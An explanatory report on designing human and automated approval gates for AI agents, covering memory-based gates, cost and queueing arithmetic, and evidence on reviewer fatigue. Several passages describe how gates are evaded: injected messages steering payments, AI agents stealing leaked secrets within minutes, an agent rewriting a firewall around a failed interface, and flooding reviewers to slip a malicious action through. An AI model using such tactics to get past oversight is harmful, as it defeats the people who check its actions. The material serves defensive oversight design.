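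A gate with memory keeps a record of earlier actions and of the data the agent has read, and checks each new proposal against that record. For the spare link, it would add up the traffic already moved there and hold the second request. The record has to cover every agent that can use the link, because the two moves could come from different agents. It also has to be protected from changes by the agents, or one could delete the entry for the first move.

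*Sapien* (2026) uses the request "refund the person who sent me money last week" to show the benefit of remembering earlier tool results. A fixed list can allow the agent to look up transactions and send money, but it cannot specify the recipient, who is unknown until the agent reads the account history, so it would also allow a payment to a thief. *Sapien*'s software writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside, then records what each tool returns and checks later calls against those results. A payment can go ahead if it matches the transaction that the agent found. Because the software writes the policy first, a malicious message in the account history cannot change it.

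In *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a list of permitted actions that kept no record of earlier actions allowed a forbidden outcome in 33 of 48 test cases in which the agent had drifted from its task. Some pairs of actions were acceptable only with a review between them, and a list that checks each action separately cannot require that review. The cases came from a purpose-built collection, so the result shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is in practice.

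Waghmare and Sufi tried a gate with memory on 2,158 recorded runs from two existing tests of agents, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the agent had read any data, the gate held every later step that could send information out, unless the operator had listed the destination as safe. The researchers could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The gate would have held all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have held 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the gate required 1,904 approvals and the simpler rule required 1,895.

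All 11 additional catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the number of catches fell back to 18. They also left out 18 other successful attacks that they could not tie to one action. Because this was a replay, nobody knows whether a reviewer would have refused the actions that the gate held. The paper is a preprint, and there has been no trial in a working organisation.

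*LatentRiskBench* (2026) gives the same final action to two evaluators, only one of which also sees the earlier steps. The difference between their results shows how much the history contributes. An operator could run a small version of this comparison before adding memory.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) goes further and concludes that checks at single points in time are structurally insufficient. This is convincing for gates without memory. A gate with a record of earlier actions still decides at one point in time, but it can refuse the step that would complete a harmful sequence. Its main limit is that somebody has to describe the sequence, or at least the outcome to avoid, in advance. For example, a gate that adds up traffic on the spare link will not detect two changes that together expose a customer database.

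### Deferring a decision

Some proposed actions can't be clearly accepted or rejected because a fact is missing. Errico proposes a separate outcome for these, called "defer". In Errico's example, an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window. The work might be legitimate, but the request is vague and nothing earlier in the session explains the timing. The gate suspends the action, keeps track of its place in the order of operations, and waits for more information or for a person.

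A held action needs a person's judgement, while a deferred action may need only a missing fact, which software can sometimes supply. If the configuration agent proposes to disable port 14 and the alarm log has not loaded yet, the gate can wait for the log before asking an engineer. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) has a similar rule for engineering work. A confirmed violation leads to refusal even if other facts are unknown. If there is no violation but a required fact is missing, the decision stays unresolved. Approval is possible only when there is no violation and all required facts are known.

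The danger of deferring actions is that they accumulate with no one responsible for them. Each deferred action needs a deadline and a named person who receives it when the deadline passes. The harm from delay counts against deferring an action just as it does against holding it.

A gate may also correct an action instead of refusing it, which can invalidate approvals from other gates. In Besanson's example, one gate corrects a wrong unit price in a purchase order after the spending gate has approved the original total. The new total may exceed the agent's spending limit. Besanson's remedy is to run every gate again on the corrected action. The order of corrections can also matter. Swapping the order of two kinds of correction changed the result in 86 of 243 test combinations.

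There is little practical evidence for any of this yet. Errico, an independent researcher, specifies what such a system must do but does not build or test one. Besanson ran a simulation with no AI model in it and calls it a demonstration of the mechanism. Both papers are preprints. An operator can adopt deferral because the reasoning is sound, but its effect on errors is not yet known.

### Fixed categories or flexible ones

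One objection to the table is that fixed categories ignore context. Deleting database records looks dangerous, but it is exactly what a user wants after asking the agent to clean up test data. With finer categories, the gate holds fewer safe actions, but categories that are too fine become a burden to keep up to date, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* notes.

The opposite objection is that flexible rules let the system choose its own oversight. If a model judges whether an action fits the user's intent, a mistaken or manipulated model can bypass the gate. Errico's design takes this risk in one place, where it allows a normally forbidden action if the context clearly matches what the user asked for. The system's confidence then determines whether a person has to confirm the action. Yet Errico also insists that nobody should trust the software that runs the agent,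 since it processes text that attackers can write.

The first objection is partly about missing information, which more discretion does not supply. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes actions that look appropriate in the conversation but break a rule because of a fact recorded elsewhere. For example, the notice agent might send a network plan to a contractor whose contract ended yesterday. A fixed rule that allows messages to contractors would let this through, and so would a capable model without access to the contract. The gate needs access to the company's records, whichever kind of rule it uses.

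A workable compromise is to let context add approval requirements freely, but remove them only on evidence that the agent cannot write. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has a rule for adding them: the agent must stop if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if it costs more than a set budget. Any one of these conditions is enough, so an agent that reports 99% confidence in a change to the shared firewall rule still has to wait if the change is irreversible or over budget.

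The gate could allow a deletion without a person's approval when the database's records show that the user created the data. The agent's statement that the data is only for testing would not be enough. The operator must choose these exceptions beforehand, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* allows only people to change such limits.

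## Weighing the cost of waiting against the harm avoided

Every action an operator chooses to hold has to wait for approval, including the great majority that are right. The gate is worthwhile only if it blocks enough wrong actions, and harmful enough ones, to outweigh the delay. An operator can check this with fairly simple arithmetic, although some of the inputs are hard to estimate.

### The break-even rule

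A gate pays for itself when

chance of error × catch rate × harm > waiting time × cost of delay + reviewer's time

The catch rate is the share of bad actions reaching the gate that it refuses. The left side is therefore the average harm the gate prevents per action. The right side is the gate's cost per action, whether the action was right or wrong.

In the company network, 1% of changes are wrong and a wrong one costs $50,000, so the expected harm is $500 per change. Suppose each change waits 10 minutes for a decision, at $5 a minute, and the reviewer spends two of those minutes on it, at $1 a minute. The gate then costs $52 per change and breaks even if the reviewer catches 10.4% of wrong changes. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it saves $68 per change on average, for a net gain of $16. At 5%, it saves $25, for a net loss of $27. The 13.6% and 5% rates come from the evidence on human review in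 the next section.

A gate can be worth having even if it misses more than four-fifths of the wrong changes, because the rule only compares having the gate with having no gate. At a 13.6% catch rate, each change still carries $432 of expected harm after review, so the agent shouldn't make a change that is worth less than that to the company.

The rule also needs a term for good actions that the reviewer refuses:

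(1 − chance of error) × share of good actions refused × cost of a refusal

Suppose the reviewer refuses 2% of good changes, and each refusal adds another hour of delay, which costs $300. That adds about $6 per change and cuts the gain from $16 to $10. If the reviewer refuses 5.4% of good changes, the gain disappears. Anybody can reach a 13.6% catch rate by refusing 13.6% of all requests at random, but the needless refusals would cost about $40 per change, and the gate would lose money. An operator who measures only the catch rate could not tell random refusals from real review.

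The average cost of a wrong change can also mislead when a few wrong changes are very expensive. If one in a hundred costs $5 million and the rest cost nothing, the average is $50,000, but a small company might not survive the first $5 million loss. For harms of that size, the operator may reasonably keep an approval gate that costs more than it saves on average, much as people buy insurance.

### How long a request waits

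The 10-minute wait follows from how busy the reviewer is. Let λ be the number of requests that arrive in an hour and μ the number that the reviewer can handle in an hour. A new request finds L others ahead of it on average, counting the one under review. Each of them takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new request, so the average wait including the review is

W = (L + 1) / μ

The number of requests in the system equals the arrival rate multiplied by how long each one stays, so L = λW. Substituting this into the first equation gives

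W = 1 / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. If 24 arrive, the wait is 1/6 of an hour, or 10 minutes, with four requests in the system on average. The table adds the cost per change from the break-even rule:

| Requests an hour | Share of reviewer's time in use | Average wait | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | $52 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | $102 |
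| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | $302 |

In this example, the reviewer handles 24 requests an hour and is idle for a fifth of the day. Five more requests an hour would make the wait six times as long. With a 13.6% catch rate, the gate saves more than it costs at 25 requests an hour, when it costs $62 per change, but not at 26, when it costs $77. The reviewer therefore has room for only one more request an hour, although a manager who sees the idle time might expect more.

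The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary widely around their average, and that the reviewer takes requests in order. λ must also be smaller than μ, or the queue keeps growing. Under the same assumptions, about one request in twenty waits more than half an hour even when the average wait is 10 minutes. An operator who sets requests to expire after 30 minutes would therefore lose a few good repairs every day.

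Real queues are probably worse than this because requests tend to come in bursts. One failed device can set off dozens of alarms, and the agent then proposes many changes in a few minutes, just when delay does the most harm.

One remedy is to send the reviewer fewer requests. If only 6 of the 24 changes need approval, the reviewer can spend five minutes on each instead of two and still keep the average wait at 10 minutes, since 1/(12 − 6) is also 1/6 of an hour. How much this helps depends on which six the gate holds. Holding all 24 changes gains $384 an hour at the 13.6% catch rate, while holding six picked at random would gain only $78. If the six chosen with the operator's scoring table include 80% of the wrong changes, the gain rises to about $976, mainly because 18 changes no longer wait. The smaller gate gains more than the larger one if its six changes include at least 44% of the wrong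 ones. These figures assume the same catch rate for both gates, although a reviewer with more than twice the time per change should catch more.

Another remedy is to add a second reviewer. Two people who share one queue of 24 requests an hour cut the average wait from 10 minutes to about 2.4. Even if the company pays both of them for the full hour, the gate then costs about $17 per change, and at a 5% catch rate it makes a small profit instead of a loss. Waiting accounted for $50 of the original $52, so in this example using only one reviewer costs more than it saves. This would not hold for a company whose changes can wait until the afternoon at no cost.

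### What slow approval did in software delivery

Software companies had approval queues long before they had AI agents, and there is some evidence on how well those queues worked. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) reports a survey of almost 1,000 people by a research programme that is now part of Google Cloud. The survey sorted respondents into four groups by how often their teams released software, how long a change took to go live, how quickly the team recovered from a failure, and how many changes failed. In the lowest-performing group, a change typically took one to six months to go live, and around half of all changes caused a problem that needed fixing.

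Some organisations required approval for any significant change from an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change advisory board (a committee that reviews proposed changes). Their staff were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest group. DORA found no evidence that the formal process was associated with a lower failure rate, which might have made it worthwhile. The earlier book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reported much the same pattern and concluded that outside approval was worse than no approval process.

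DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in larger batches, which are more likely to break something. The survey data supported this. The same could easily happen at an agent's gate. If every request waits 10 minutes, an engineer has a good reason to configure the agent to put 40 commands into one request. The queue gets shorter, but the reviewer has to check all 40 commands at once.

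The survey can't show that approval caused the poor results. Its statistical model rests on correlations, and DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so the failures may have come first. Company size may also explain part of the link, since organisations with more than 5,000 employees did worse and DORA thinks they tend to have heavier processes. DORA drew its initial sample from its own and its sponsors' contact lists, and respondents described their own teams. The link between approvals and performance was also among the statistically weaker ones in the model.

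The 2.6 figure is also hard to interpret because one of the four measures that define the lowest group is the time a change takes to go live, which includes waiting for approval. Slow approval would therefore push a team towards the lowest group even if it did no other harm. The finding on failure rates is more useful because it doesn't follow from the definitions, but a survey of this size could miss a modest improvement.

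DORA still recommends approval. It accepts that no single person should control a change from beginning to end, and advises that another member of the same team review every change, with automated limits as a further check. For example, software could block a change that raises storage costs above a set amount even if a colleague has approved it. The programme's guidance page, *Streamlining change approval*, warns that people far from a change may not understand its effects. It also warns against sending all changes through the same process, and suggests identifying high-risk ones early for extra scrutiny.

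For the network company, this means the reviewer should be an engineer who knows the routers. The guidance also suggests measuring how long changes wait for approval. This is easy at a gate because the software can record when each request arrives and when the reviewer decides. An operator can then replace the 10 minutes in the break-even rule with the measured wait.

### Where gates slow a cascade

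The $50,000 in the rule includes the cost of any errors a wrong change causes in other agents, so a gate's position affects how much it saves. In the model of spread, if each wrong output causes r = 1.5 more, one error grows to 20.8 wrong outputs in total after five rounds.

A single gate before the first action either stops the whole cascade or has no effect on it. It therefore multiplies the average total by (1 − c), where c is the catch rate. Gates at every later handoff work differently. The first wrong action goes ahead, but each wrong output then causes only r(1 − c) others, and the total after n rounds becomes

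1 + r(1 − c) + [r(1 − c)]² + … + [r(1 − c)]ⁿ

The cascade dies out only if r(1 − c) is below 1, which means that c has to exceed 1 − 1/r. At r = 1.5 that is one-third, and at r = 3 it is two-thirds. The table compares the 13.6% rate with 89%, a figure for an automated checker whose source is in the section on such checkers:

| Catch rate | No gate | One gate before the first action | Gates at every later handoff |
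|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 20.8 | 18.0 | 12.6 |
| 89% | 20.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

At 13.6%, the cascade keeps growing even with a gate at every handoff. At 89%, one gate provides nearly all of the benefit. But the 2.3 is an average of very different outcomes. A gate before the action stops 89 out of 100 wrong actions, and the other 11 spread as if there were no gate. With gates at the handoffs instead, all 100 take place, but few lead to anything more. An operator should therefore put the gate before the action if the action itself is dangerous, as with the firewall rule shared with a partner. Gates at the handoffs suit an action that is harmless until other agents respond to it. Disabling port 14 is nearly harmless in this way if an engineer soon turns it back on.

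Each additional gate also adds a wait. If harm rises in proportion to the number of wrong outputs, gates at every handoff with a 13.6% catch rate prevent about $196 of harm per change. Five rounds of waiting and review cost $260, so these gates lose about $64, while a single gate gains $16. At an 89% catch rate, one gate prevents $445 of harm and gates at every handoff prevent $471. The four extra waits must cost less than the additional $26 of harm prevented, so each can last little more than a minute.

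The reviewer's workload is a more immediate problem. If each of the 24 changes an hour leads to one action each by the billing, access and notice agents, gating every change and action produces 96 requests an hour. One person can handle 30. Gates at every handoff are therefore practical only if software makes most of the decisions or most of the handoffs carry little risk.

The model also assumes, optimistically, that each gate has an independent chance of catching the error. A reviewer who has accepted that port 14 is faulty will probably accept the resulting billing credit. The second gate is more useful if its reviewer sees evidence that the first reviewer did not, such as whether the customer's equipment was still sending traffic.

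### When waiting causes the harm

So far, delay has cost a steady $5 a minute. But during a break-in, most of the loss can occur within a few minutes, and an approval that comes afterwards is too late to prevent it.

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for secrets belonging to other organisations' applications, then used them to act inside those organisations. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that, five minutes after starting its search, one agent had found a leaked secret, signed in under the application's identity, and begun taking data from Azure Key Vault, a Microsoft service for storing passwords and keys. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong version of the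 vault's interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent had corrected the version and succeeded without human help.

GitGuardian, which wrote that article, sells protection against leaked secrets and so benefits if the danger looks urgent. Infobae's news report *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) also gives the five-minute figure, but notes that it comes from one observed case and is not an average.

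The published times for other attacks with AI agents are longer, though they cover different stretches of an attack. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports a case from Google's researchers in which attackers went from a compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. The FBI reported that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (2026) describes a criminal who planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Some attackers also keep people involved. The security company CrowdStrike found that a human operator steered the agents at key decision points in a campaign against more than 200 organisations.

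A gate with a 10-minute average wait could be fast enough to stop an attack that takes three hours, but not one that takes five minutes. Suppose the network company's monitoring software detects a credential theft after one minute and requests permission to suspend the credential, leaving four minutes for approval. In the queue of 24 requests an hour, only about a third are answered within four minutes. If the reviewer handles the alarm immediately, the chance of an answer in time rises to about 86%. Both figures assume that the reviewer is at work, and an attack at two in the morning would be much more likely to succeed.

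IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* reports on a March 2026 conference where Francis deSouza of Google Cloud said that having a person approve many defensive steps was too slow against an attack by AI agents. Emma Smith, head of security at the telecommunications company Vodafone, argued that human approval would not last as a solution for large operations, because security teams already rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, said his company had stopped using people in "some high-confidence use cases" so that it could respond faster.

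Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx was more doubtful. He said many organisations do not have good enough security to support hiring more staff, and are not ready to let AI control their defence either. David Boda of Nationwide Building Society, a British lender, would not let an agent lead his defence today, though he considers it his job to make that possible in future.

PayPal's approach and Boda's view conflict less than they seem to. PayPal removed people from selected cases, while Boda objects to putting an agent in charge of the whole defence. A company could follow both by letting software suspend a suspicious credential on its own and leaving an engineer to decide whether to shut down a network. DeSouza and Yalon work for companies that sell security products, so neither is a neutral judge of how much automation other companies need.

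On 24 July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice that calls for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions. It also advises organisations to start with lower-risk uses and give agents more autonomy only as confidence grows. But the agency also says that agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders. The advice is general and does not cover urgent, high-impact actions for which approval would come too late.

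### Approving defensive actions in advance

In that case, a person could approve a type of defensive action once, with strict limits, and let software carry it out whenever the agreed conditions occur. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* allows this for traffic blocks that expire automatically. The risk is that false alarms will cause the software to block legitimate work.

The network company can estimate how many false alarms it could tolerate. Suppose that suspending a credential for 30 minutes costs $150 if the alarm is false, and that a completed theft costs $50,000. In the ordinary queue, approval comes too late for two-thirds of thefts, so waiting costs about $33,500 per real attack. Even if a reviewer would have rejected every suspension based on a false alarm, acting immediately is cheaper if there are fewer than about 220 false alarms per real attack. If the reviewer handles alarms before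 other work, approval comes too late for only about 14% of thefts, and the limit drops to about 45 false alarms per real attack.

If cutting off the whole network costs $20,000 each time, however, acting immediately makes sense only when there are fewer than two false alarms per real attack. If the reviewer handles alarms before other work, at least three in four alarms would have to be real to justify acting without approval. Few monitoring systems are likely to be that accurate, so a person should still approve a full network shutdown.

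These dollar figures are invented, but the gap between 220 and 2 is wide enough that moderate changes to them would not reverse the result. The argument for advance approval is strong when an action affects one credential or connection and ends by itself, but it weakens quickly as the action affects more people.

An emergency change that is meant to end by itself needs testing to confirm that it does. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* (2026) describes an intruder who used an AI coding agent inside an Australian energy utility. When the agent failed to change the firewall through its normal interface, it downloaded the settings, edited them and uploaded the new version. The firewall then became unreachable. A defender's agent could make the same mistake, and a command to restore the old settings can't reach a firewall that has dropped off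 the network. The timer that ends an emergency change therefore has to run on the firewall itself. Replacing a firewall's entire settings file is also too broad an action to approve in advance, even if the purpose is to block a single address.

The operator must also decide what triggers the action. According to Cybersecurity360's *Artex*, Microsoft advises that the most reliable sign of such attacks is a burst of varied and unusual requests from the same source within a short time. Google's researchers say in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) that attackers' tools currently sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces that make them easier to catch. The researchers expect the tools to become stealthier, so a trigger that works well now may later miss more attacks or raise more false alarms.

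An attacker who learns the trigger could also set it off to lock out the company's staff. A limit on how many credentials the software can suspend in an hour would contain the damage. Any suspension beyond the limit would go to a person, who would at least know that something unusual was happening.

Before approving a type of action in advance, the company can run the software without letting it act. Randall Degges of the software security company Snyk suggested a version of this to IT Brew. He would log the AI's decisions, have a person judge whether they would have decided the same way, and remove the person as agreement approaches 100%. This cheap test would produce the false-alarm figures needed for the calculation above, but a single agreement score is too crude. If the AI and the engineer agree on 990 of 1,000 decisions, the other ten could be trivial, or they could include every case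 in which the software would have shut down a network. The company should score each type of action separately and check the decisions against what later turned out to be true, since the engineer can also be wrong.

Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that faster response is the wrong goal. In its example, a German manufacturer hires a software vendor to organise one customer's engineering drawings, and the vendor's account then requests another customer's drawing. The file service can refuse immediately, without knowing whether the cause is a mistake, a thief or an agent, because the drawing was never part of the job. Such a refusal is a better defence than a quick approval wherever the operator can define the job precisely. It would not by itself have stopped the five-minute theft, because the stolen identity evidently had permission to read the vault. Someone would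 have had to withhold that permission before the secret leaked.

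## Setting up human review so that it catches errors

Whether the gate in the company network is worthwhile depends mostly on how many wrong changes the reviewer rejects. The 13.6% and 5% catch rates in the break-even calculation come from a test in which people approved a coding agent's commands. An operator can probably do better by designing the review well, although the evidence for particular designs is weaker than the evidence that people miss errors.

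### A test with 1,053 people

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people answer these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

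Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. An automated checker did far better on the same commands.

A bad command could not damage the testers' own work, and people guarding their own systems may be more careful. On the other hand, the command was clearly dangerous, and a subtle error such as a wrong port number is probably harder to notice. Each tester saw only one bad command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between people and doesn't show how any one person changed as they tired. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall is due to that rather than to fatigue.

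Anthropic also sells the automated checker and published these results to explain why it was making the checker the default. In an independent commentary, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wanted outside confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions, but readily accepted that constant requests to click "OK" do not produce safe behaviour.

### Why approval rates are hard to interpret

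In everyday use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign of habit and the second as one of closer scrutiny. Both readings are plausible, but neither figure alone shows how carefully people review.

In the company network, 1% of changes are wrong, so a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. A reviewer who refused 3% of requests at random would approve 97% and catch only 3% of the wrong ones. An operator should therefore expect a high approval rate with a good agent, whether or not anybody reads the requests. The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions that never produce a prompt. About 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

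People can reject a plan simply because they want something else. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was going in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A reviewer could therefore reject four plans in ten as off the point and still approve a plan that would delete a database.

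Developers who review code carefully don't reliably review an agent's actions carefully either. In the same survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be chance. The developers reported their own behaviour, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

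### Why people miss bad requests

The catch rate was much higher in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). People without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as spending money and sending messages. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who reviewed each action separately blocked about 60% of them.

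The actions were easier to understand than shell commands and the session was short, which probably helped. Bad actions were also common, at 7 in 18, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. Psychologists have found that rarity alone makes people miss targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that was present either half the time or 1% of the time. They missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones. The 1% rate matches the share of wrong changes in the company network.

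Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people miss rare targets mostly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because they become worse at telling targets from other items. Radiologists and airport security staff show the same pattern as beginners. In some experiments, this pattern appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. A reviewer at an approval gate gets rough feedback of this kind whenever an approved change causes no trouble, and it nearly always suggests that approving was fine. But most of these studies tested people looking at pictures, so they show why a reviewer might miss a rare bad command, not how often that will happen.

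A second cause is automation bias, in which reviewers rely too heavily on the system's output and stop forming their own view of the task. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Some of these defects passed the available checks, which the instructions had warned covered only basic functions. In the 71 tasks with such a defect, participants found and fixed it in 28. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not have revealed most of the misses.

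A failed check made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before one.

Approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests accumulate, is harder to observe in ordinary work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions early in their records and 36.8% later. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, the agents received updates during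 the study, and the study did not measure code quality, so the reviewers may have been partly right to approve more.

### One action, a batch or a whole plan

In most current products, the reviewer approves actions one at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found this kind of approval in 15 of the 21 agent systems it examined, and notes that one coding task can produce dozens of prompts. Each request is precise, but the reviewer may lose track of the actions' combined effect.

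A plan shows the purpose of an action, and people seem most willing to object to the purpose. But the finished commands may not match the plan, as in the example of the east and west routers.

A batch means fewer requests, but 55% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues found large or multi-file changes difficult to review.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks at selected points along the way. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, which also reduced the total time, especially when the agent went wrong early. The study supports asking early, but users' preferences and the time saved don't show that these checks catch dangerous actions.

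At the network company, a reviewer could sensibly approve the plan first and then the exact commands for each step that needs human approval. The reviewer could approve changes in a batch if they are of the same type and have the same consequences, such as identical updates to ten routers, but should be able to refuse one without deciding on the other nine.

### What the reviewer sees

A request should show the change, its reach, the evidence for it and how to undo it. For the wrong-port error, with invented details, it might look like this:

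| Part of the request | What the engineer reads |
|---|---|
| Change | Disable port 14 on the east router |
| Reach | 40 customers lose service; the billing, access and notice agents will act on the result |
| Evidence | Alarms in the past 10 minutes: port 14, none; port 15, 212 |
| Undo | An engineer can turn the port back on in seconds, but cannot recall notices already sent |

An engineer who reads the third row can see that the agent has picked the wrong port. If that row contained only the diagnostic agent's conclusion, "port 14 is faulty", the engineer would have nothing to check it against. The software that runs the gate should therefore take the evidence and the reach directly from the alarm log and the operator's map. The agent can add its reasons, clearly marked as its own.

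Many prompts fall well short of this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and identified uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. For example, a prompt to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

One remedy, proposed in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), is a system that first runs each shell command in an isolated sandbox, so that the approver can check the observed effects against the task. To do the same, a network operator would need a test network that behaves like the real one, and a test there cannot show how customers will respond.

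Showing exactly what will change may also encourage closer reading. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, were less likely to let through four risky types of action, including destructive commands. This could simply be because careful developers both inspect diffs and scrutinize risky actions.

The line "all tests passed" needs more caution. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Every hidden defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed its tests. A request that reports tests should list what they covered, and preferably what they left out.

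The response options given to reviewers matter too. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. If an engineer refuses to disable port 14 because no port should go down during business hours, the agent should not then propose disabling port 15. They also advise against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from fatigue. If an "always allow" button appears after the twentieth approval, a tired reviewer could click it and create a permanent rule.

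### Who reviews, and what happens if nobody answers

The programming experiment supports choosing a reviewer who knows the routers. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but one would expect more skilled programmers to fix more defects. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

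Warning reviewers about past incidents is unlikely to be enough to make them review carefully. Among surveyed developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Knowing about incidents clearly did not prevent careless approval, though it probably does not cause it.

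A second reviewer may help with the most dangerous actions. If two people each caught 13.6% of wrong changes independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. In practice they will often miss the same things, and each may rely on the other. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier experiments in which two people searched for rare targets gave conflicting results. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's submissions. This is easy to try, but they did not test it.

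Every request also needs a named person on duty, a deputy and a deadline. If the first person has not opened the request by halfway to the deadline, it should go to the deputy. If neither answers by the deadline, the action should not run. The agent can meanwhile take a step that needs no approval, such as moving traffic to the spare link for 30 minutes. The agent should resubmit an expired request only with fresh evidence, since the fault may have moved or gone.

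A reviewer may open a request before being ready to decide on it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends measuring both the time until a person acknowledges a handoff and the time until that person is competently in control. The difference between the two could be considerable if the request arrives at two in the morning.

### Setting a limit on the reviewer's load

A reviewer who gets 24 requests an hour will reach 50 in a little over two hours, while one who gets six an hour will take more than eight. If attention falls with the number of requests, as Anthropic's results suggest, the catch rate after 50 requests could be nearer 5% than 17%. A 5% catch rate is below the 10.4% at which the company's gate breaks even.

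Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer, risk level and time period. When requests exceed it, the system should slow the agents, pause the less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The network company might start with a limit of 50 requests a shift, then raise or lower it based on its own tests. Nobody knows whether breaks restore attention in this kind of work, so the company should test that too.

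The easiest way to slow an agent's requests is to limit how many can await review at once. The configuration agent, for example, could be allowed at most five unanswered requests. At that limit, it could still read logs and prepare changes, but it could not submit another request until someone answered one. Routine changes should stop before urgent repairs do. The system should never approve requests automatically to shorten a long queue, because anyone able to create a long queue could then get a bad action through.

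An attacker might also use the queue to wear the reviewer down. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything for the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When all 125 actions went to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When only the riskiest 64% of actions went to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. In a second simulation, the attacker hid one malicious action among 50 harmless ones. It got through 40% of the time when the gate sent most routine actions to the reviewer, but never when the gate sent only about a quarter.

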